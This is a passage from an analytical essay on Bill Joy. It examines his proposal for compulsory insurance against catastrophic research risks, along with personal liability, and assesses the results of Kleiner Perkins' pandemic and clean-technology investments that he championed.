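A laboratory accident that starts a pandemic could harm people who had no part in the research. Farquhar and colleagues worked out how the kind of insurance Joy proposed might apply to such accidents, though they did not draw on him. They were responding to the H5N1 experiments. A study commissioned by the US government had put numbers on the risks of such research but described the benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. Farquhar and colleagues proposed putting a price on the risk and adding it to the cost of the grant. Scientists would still judge whether a project was worth its cost, but the cost would include the danger to the public.

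They found two reasons why this has no working insurance market. A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people, which would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. The risk is also hard to model, and so few laboratories would need cover that building a model might cost more than an insurer could earn.

The lack of a loss record is the less serious obstacle. An analyst can break an accident into the steps that would have to occur, estimate the probability of each from laboratory records and models of how disease spreads, and multiply the probabilities. Insurers already sell cover against terrorism and cyberattacks, where past losses are a poor guide. But estimates can differ enormously. If one expert puts the chance of the hypothetical $10 billion accident at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the premium is either $10 million, which might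 force the laboratory to close, or $100,000, which would hardly change its behaviour.

The harder problem is that a catastrophe could do more damage than insurers can cover. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and that the capital behind all American property and casualty insurance is around $1.1 trillion. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is again $10 million a year. But an insurer that will pay no more than $20 billion needs to charge only 1/100,000 × $20 billion, or $200,000, which is 2 percent of the expected damage. Joy wanted the most dangerous work to cost the most, but the premium stops rising once the potential damage exceeds the insurers' limit.

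The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. As Farquhar and colleagues describe, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made plant operators buy as much insurance as the market would sell, and later versions made the whole industry share more than $10 billion of further costs. But operators do not have to set that money aside in advance, and protecting them from costs above the limit can encourage them to take too much risk.

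Insurers can also be judgment-proof. Russell Coker, in his blog post about the talk, *Bill Joy*, saw some merit in the idea because he thought the US government had regulated so badly. But he pointed out that nothing would stop an insurer from "just taking a chance" and running up debts it could never repay, as many banks had. The objection is serious because an insurer could collect premiums for decades on a once-a-century disaster, then fail when it came. Governments usually deal with this by making insurers hold enough capital, so the scheme would still need a regulator.

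Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, applies the idea to developers of the most advanced AI systems. He finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude the worst cases, such as war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. He proposes making a few major developers buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally from one specialised insurer they jointly own. Such an insurer could know its few customers well, which would help with Shavell's condition, and would have no rivals to undercut by charging too little. This design is better than anything Joy described, but the size of the loss it can cover is still limited. Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover human extinction, and hopes that precautions against smaller disasters would also make the largest ones less likely.

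For risks the market can't insure, Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government charge the premium itself, though he concedes that for extinction this would be a tax on dangerous activity. Farquhar and colleagues propose something similar for biology: a public body estimates the risk and laboratories pay the expected cost. This would also cover deliberate misuse, which liability insurance handles poorly. An insurer pays when a court finds its customer liable, and a court might spend years deciding whether a laboratory was to blame for an attack by a terrorist who had read its paper. The government's study had found the risk from malicious acts at least as large as the risk from accidents, so ordinary liability insurance could miss half the danger or more.

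Interest in the idea has continued but has not produced a market. In *Insurance Incentives for Reducing Biological Risks*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) calls it "a relatively new area" and wants insurers that already cover terrorism and pandemics to help develop it.

### Had Joy changed his mind about markets?

In 2003 Joy told Reiss that market mechanisms did not address catastrophic risk, but by 2006 he was recommending a market mechanism for it. The two views are consistent, because his complaint in 2003 was that catastrophe did not appear in anyone's costs, and compulsory insurance would put it there. He connected the two ideas in a 2004 *New York Times Magazine* interview. According to Heron's summary, he said that markets were "extremely good at go" and "not very good at stop", and proposed insurance for research that a company's peers considered risky. The cost of the insurance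 might bankrupt a company or scare off its investors, which would stop some of that research.

His views on government are harder to reconcile. He had told Reiss that centralised strategies did not work and that scientists should police themselves. Yet a market in catastrophe insurance needs a government to make companies buy cover, define their liability and check that insurers can pay. For the largest risks, the government would probably have to set the price as well. Joy could fairly promise more accountability, but his promise of "less regulation" is doubtful outside his drug example. He did see that the plan needed political support, and told the TED audience it might have to wait for a change of administration.

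### Personal liability

Joy also said at TED that scientists, technologists, businessmen and engineers "don't have any personal responsibility for the consequences of their actions". Taken literally, this was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues note that in most countries, someone whose negligence led to a catastrophe would already be liable. But negligence can be hard to prove. After poorly maintained drains caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England in 2007, prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party was negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays even if no one proves carelessness, would deal with such cases.

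Hardly any scientist could pay even a small part of a $10 billion claim, so damages would deter individuals even less than they deter companies. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit, though he adds that these penalties are costly for society to impose. Joy did not say whether by personal liability he meant damages or prison. Either would go much further than the oath he had recommended in 2000.

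Shavell also discusses extending liability to people who have their own money and some control over the company, such as shareholders. Venture capitalists often have both. Joy had been a venture capitalist for a year by then, but he did not include investors on his list.

Personal liability is least workable for published research, which worried Joy more than almost anything else. Scientists can reduce the chance of a laboratory accident by being careful, but they cannot control what a stranger does with their paper years later. If the law punished them for any misuse, cautious people would avoid whole subjects, including work on vaccines and treatments. If it punished only those who should have foreseen the misuse, a court would have to decide after the disaster whether it was foreseeable, which an editor or review board could have judged before publication.

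## Investing instead of campaigning: the pandemic fund and clean technology

By 2006 Joy had largely stopped campaigning. He told the TED audience that he didn't really talk about dangerous technology any more because enough depressing things were already going on. While working on his book, he had lived in a New York hotel room full of books about plague and nuclear attack, and his friends had worried about him. He was in the city on 11 September 2001, and afterwards thousands of other people began writing about the subject. He gave up the book and joined Kleiner Perkins to look for inventions that might help with the same problems. He named three areas that excited him: cheap computers for education, the environment and pandemics. The firm set aside money for the last two.

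### The pandemic fund

Kleiner Perkins announced its $200 million Pandemic and Bio Defense Fund on 16 February 2006. VentureBeat (2006) called it the first fund in the country dedicated to biodefence and preventing pandemics. The firm planned to spend the money over about three years on surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and drugs.

Joy said at TED that governments were talking about stockpiling only one antiviral, Tamiflu, and that flu viruses were already showing resistance to it. He wanted several drugs that doctors could combine, as they do against HIV. He also wanted networks to detect outbreaks, tests that laboratories could develop quickly for a new strain, and vaccines that covered many strains and were fast to make. He counted ten gaps in pandemic defenses and hoped to bring ten projects to market "in the next couple years".

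He justified the effort by saying that a pandemic would kill about a thousand times as many people as a normal flu season, which was probably too high. Beth Seidenberg, a doctor and partner at the firm, put ordinary flu deaths at half a million a year worldwide, and the 1918 pandemic killed about 100 times that many people. Adjusted for population growth since 1918, the ratio is several hundred, which is still ample reason to prepare.

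Joy and Brook Byers, a senior partner at the firm, gave different accounts of how the fund began. Joy said the op-ed on the 1918 genome had worried Byers and John Doerr, the firm's best-known investor, who then began looking at how prepared the world was. Byers told BioWorld (2006) that the firm had discussed the risk of a bird flu pandemic in its strategic planning in 2005, which led it to look for similar areas with "big needs and not much innovation". Both accounts can be true, since the op-ed appeared four months before the fund and bird flu was in the news throughout. But a firm with a long history in biotechnology could well have had the idea without Joy.

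Joy does not seem to have run the fund either. According to the announcement, which quoted Byers, Doerr and Seidenberg, the firm's partners were collectively responsible for managing it. Seidenberg helped manage the fund and joined the board of BioCryst, an Alabama drug company that received its first investment. The fund's results are therefore better evidence about the strategy Joy supported than about his skill at picking companies.

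### What the fund achieved

BioCryst was developing a flu antiviral called peramivir and hoped for more government money. American regulators authorised the drug for emergency use during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, a success that came only a little later than Joy had hoped. But peramivir attacks the same viral enzyme as Tamiflu, so it did little to provide the combination of different drugs he wanted against resistance. BioCryst began testing another antiviral, galidesivir, on COVID-19 patients in April 2020, and dropped it as a COVID treatment that December after seeing no benefit.

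Kleiner Perkins first backed the vaccine company Novavax in 2006. Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* (2020) reported that a failed late-stage trial had crushed Novavax's share price not long before COVID-19 arrived. The company's COVID vaccine then proved about 90 percent effective in large trials, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not authorise it until July 2022, some 19 months after the first COVID vaccines. Manufacturing problems caused much of the delay. The vaccine was good, but it did not solve the problem of speed that Joy had described in 2006. Kleiner Perkins deserves only modest credit for a product that appeared so long after its first investment.

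The fund's other companies had less to do with pandemic flu. Trius Therapeutics developed antibiotics against resistant bacteria, and Cubist Pharmaceuticals bought it for more than $700 million. Breathe Technologies designed a portable ventilator. Hill-Rom, a medical equipment maker, bought Breathe for $128 million in 2019 and in March 2020 announced plans to increase production of the ventilator. None of the companies Axios highlighted worked on surveillance, the first area on the firm's list.

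Kleiner Perkins never raised a second pandemic fund. Seidenberg told Primack (2014), in *Silicon Valley's earlier effort to stop pandemics like Ebola*, that the returns would be "fine", but gave no figures. She said the firm had simply stopped raising small specialised funds, whose lack of variety can hurt their short-term performance. She also said that plenty of scientists had been looking for money, so a shortage of ideas was not the reason.

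Her explanation of which companies the fund would back is more useful. A company built around a single pandemic needs that pandemic to happen and governments to then buy its product. If the pandemic has a 3 percent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once during a ten-year fund is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent. If the product also has a one in three chance of working, the chance of a payoff falls to about 9 percent.

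Venture capitalists often accept odds like these, but they want an enormous profit when an investment succeeds. A pandemic company may not be able to deliver one, because governments are the main customers and will resist high prices in an emergency. Doerr had also promised that the fund's innovations would reach the developing world at "universally affordable prices". Seidenberg therefore looked for companies whose drugs or methods also had an ordinary use, and helped them develop a pandemic product as well. This was sensible for investors, but it left out products useful only in a pandemic, which are the ones the market is least likely to provide.

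Government can fill that gap by paying for development and promising to buy the result. Seidenberg said she had travelled to Washington once or twice a month to press for an agency that would do this. Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in 2006. She and her partners had wanted it to copy the public-private partnerships of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2020 BARDA awarded Moderna $483 million for its COVID vaccine, more than twice the size of the Kleiner Perkins fund. Seidenberg may have overstated her influence, since the account is her own and many other people wanted such an agency. But if the lobbying improved BARDA or sped up its creation even slightly, it may well have done more good than the investments.

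### Twenty-five wanted breakthroughs

On the day it announced the pandemic fund, Kleiner Perkins also committed $100 million to clean technology from a new $600 million general fund. The firm raised the figure to $200 million that September, according to its *Kleiner, Perkins, Caufield & Byers Doubles Commitment to Global Greentech Innovation* (2006), and was by then backing 11 clean technology companies. Clean technology became Joy's main work. In *Software Guru* (2007), a Reuters report, he called the response to climate change "a much larger opportunity" than the internet.

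Joy expected much of the progress to come from new materials. At TED he praised carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that are extremely strong and conduct electricity well, and he looked forward to engineering at the nanoscale. This enthusiasm was odd because he had earlier wanted to give up parts of nanotechnology. Joy could reply that he had feared machines that copy themselves, which nanotubes cannot do, though knowledge gained in making better materials may also help someone make more dangerous things. Kurzweil had argued in 2000 that nanotechnology comes from ordinary progress across many industries, and Joy was now helping to fund some of that progress.

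Joy first decided what the world needed, then looked for a company. He and his colleagues listed about 25 "grand challenges" and searched for scientists who could meet them. Scientific American's *Go for Broke* describes how he approached desalination, which cost about $1 per cubic metre of fresh water. Joy asked what it would take to do it for 10 cents. He imagined a box that turned seawater into clean water and salt, then asked how much energy it would need, in what form, and what the salt water would do to the box.

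The search for such a box failed. In *Bill Joy*, a 2011 *Fortune* article by Scott Woolley, Joy explained that nobody had found a way to avoid using heat, and that hot salt water is terribly corrosive. He moved on to cleaning used water. The method at least made it clear when an idea had failed, which is harder to see when an investor starts with a company and then looks for reasons to like it.

### What happened to the companies

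Joy told Woolley that small wind turbines could cost ten times as much per watt as large ones, and that FloDesign could close or greatly narrow the gap with a turbine based on aircraft engines. Wind-Works' *FloDesign Ogin* reports that the company, later renamed Ogin, raised more than $150 million before going into receivership. New Zealand's public pension fund bought $30 million of its shares in 2013 and wrote the investment down to zero in June 2016. NZ Herald (2017) reported that by April 2017 Ogin had sold its turbine applications platform to the Danish manufacturer Vestas and was closing down.

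In the same interview Joy described a cheap battery for storing power at home that would use water in its electrolyte, the material through which charged particles move between a battery's two ends. Aquion Energy developed similar batteries filled with salt water, but filed for bankruptcy in 2017 after laying off 80 percent of its staff. Greentech Media's *Saltwater's Second Wave* put the venture capital and debt Aquion had raised at $190 million. A new owner bought its assets for $9.16 million, about 5 percent of that sum, and announced that operations would resume. According to SolarQuotes, by June 2018 the new owner was not supporting batteries already sold, and the old warranties were void.

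Solidia has lasted longer. It makes a cement that needs a cooler kiln and absorbs carbon dioxide as it hardens into concrete. In an essay for *The WorldPost*, Joy wrote that it could reduce the overall carbon footprint by up to 70 percent and cut costs without subsidies. A demonstration project with funding from Alberta was cancelled in 2019. In June 2024 the company licensed some of its patents to CalPortland, a large building materials company in the western United States, and sold it some laboratory and plant equipment (Solidia Technologies, 2024). The announcement gave the possible carbon saving as up to 50 percent. The technology may still spread through licences, but the equipment sale suggests that Solidia is not on course to transform the cement industry itself.

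Joy's most specific predictions concerned Ionic Materials, a Massachusetts company he found while searching for a better battery. He remained involved after leaving Kleiner Perkins in 2014. Ionic had invented a solid plastic electrolyte to replace the flammable liquid in lithium-ion batteries. Joy said it would also make cheap alkaline batteries rechargeable. In DW's *Is the savior battery nigh?* (2017), he called the technology "a black swan", meaning a rare breakthrough.

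In a 2017 interview with Gardels, Joy said that the first batteries should be in high-volume production in two to three years, or by 2020. He hoped that storing and retrieving a kilowatt-hour on the grid would cost less than a cent. He was a little more cautious in *Tech Guru Bill Joy Unveils a Battery to Challenge Lithium-Ion* (Eckhouse, 2017), saying the technology could be ready for wider use within five years. Ionic aimed for a battery costing as little as $30 per kilowatt-hour by about 2022. DW compared this with $162 for a lithium-ion pack from a new Korean factory.

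Ionic raised $65 million in 2018 from investors including Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi. The Information later reported that it had dismissed more than 40 people, nearly its entire workforce, and planned to sell its equipment. IDTechEx's *Ionic Materials* dates the closure to mid-2024 and attributes it to financial difficulties and strong competition. Joy was therefore wrong about both the product and the timetable.

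Logan Goldie-Scot, an analyst at Bloomberg New Energy Finance, had told Eckhouse why this might happen. The price of lithium-ion packs had fallen 73 percent between 2010 and 2016, and manufacturers were still finding ways to make them cheaper. A new battery had to beat the price lithium-ion would reach by the time the new battery's factory was ready, and Ionic had no factory. Joy acknowledged to Eckhouse that the company was "starting from a zero base", but he thought its materials were cheap enough to overcome the disadvantage.

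### Did the clean-tech investing fail?

Joy denied that Kleiner Perkins's clean-tech investing had failed, and in his *WorldPost* essay he wrote that "The grand challenge approach works". The early financial results were poor. Reuters' *How cleantech tarnished Kleiner and VC star John Doerr* found that of 38 green investments on the firm's website, only one company had been sold and three had gone public. Doerr pointed out that the portfolio's revenue had grown by 70 percent in 2012, to $2.4 billion, but revenue does not measure profit or returns to investors. Primack's *Kleiner Perkins explains itself to investors* (2013) reported that the firm had significantly cut its valuations of many companies. Kleiner Perkins left Joy out of its fifteenth fund when it decided to move away from clean technology, according to Fortune's *Kleiner trial suggests that cleantech wasn't the real problem* (2015).

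Most of the industry did badly too. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) examined companies that received their first major round of venture funding between 2006 and 2011. Venture capitalists put more than $25 billion into clean technology in those years and lost over half of it. Joy had said in 2011 that he did not want "a 90-percent mortality rate" among his companies. Gaddy and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the clean-tech companies funded after 2007 failed to return the money first invested, although some survived.

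The type of company mattered a great deal:

| Type of clean-tech company | Returned per $1 invested |
| --- | --- |
| Software | about $3.50 |
| Finance for building projects | $0.25 |
| New materials, chemicals or processes | about $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |

New materials, Joy's favourite category, lost early investors more than $600 million, the most of any category. Gaddy and colleagues explain that such companies need a lot of capital and take a long time to develop, then have to sell to buyers who care mainly about price. Established companies also rarely acquired them. Several makers of thin-film solar cells, including Kleiner's Miasole, struggled to match the scale of ordinary silicon panel production, much as Ionic later struggled to compete with lithium-ion batteries.

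The study is a limited test of Joy's claim because it covers the whole industry and counts companies as failures if they had gone three years without new funding or a sale, which could miss some late successes. Doerr admits that many of the firm's climate investments failed, but says that the survivors began to do extremely well by 2019 and that $1 billion of green investments became worth $3 billion.

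If that is right, the portfolio as a whole made money. Tripling an investment works out at about 12 percent a year over ten years, or 8 percent over fifteen, before fees. That is a respectable return, but well below what investors expect from an opportunity larger than the internet. Doerr's figure is also a valuation by an interested party, and it may depend heavily on its date. Shares in Beyond Meat, the plant-based meat company that Joy cites as one of his grand challenges, soared after it went public in 2019 but later lost nearly all their value.

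Joy was probably right that the firm's clean-tech investing was not a complete financial failure. His stronger claim, that the grand challenge approach works, has much less support. Of the four companies above, two closed, one went bankrupt and one has resorted to licensing its technology. These were among the companies he promoted most, so they are not a random sample, but they should have been better than average.

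The idea of grand challenges influenced other investors. In Fortune's *John Doerr on why he joined Bill Gates billion dollar energy fund* (2016), Doerr credited Joy with being the first to articulate it. Gates's fund was designed to last 20 years, whereas venture capitalists usually want to sell a company within three to five years of a major investment. The longer timeline gives materials that are difficult to develop a better chance, though it would not by itself have protected Ionic from cheaper lithium-ion batteries.

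### What Joy still feared

Joy continued to worry about dangerous technology while he invested. In a 2013 interview with *Wired*, he pointed to internet botnets, networks of hijacked computers that attackers can control together. He had given a similar warning ten years earlier, when he said the world had been lucky with computer viruses.

Joy spoke to *Wired* again in 2017, when he was promoting Ionic. He considered genetics the most dangerous of the three GNR fields and thought AI carried real risks too. He explained that he was better at inventing things than at lobbying, and that he did not know how to slow technology down. The second reason fits his failure to finish a book of remedies that satisfied him. In 2006 he had said that investing was no substitute for the policies he wanted.

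The second part is harder to accept given what happened at Kleiner Perkins. Seidenberg's lobbying had helped create an agency that was still funding vaccines 14 years later, while several of the inventions Joy championed never reached a mass market. Her task was easier, because she was asking Congress to spend money on defences and Joy would have been asking scientists to give something up. But he had supported defences since the op-ed and could have lobbied for them too.

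The 2017 interview appears to be Joy's last substantial public statement on AI, so his ranking of genetics above AI predates today's AI systems, and he may no longer hold it. 3 Generations' *Thought of the Day*, posted during the coronavirus crisis, features him on people's reluctance to acknowledge climate change and compares it to their failure to see the pandemic coming.
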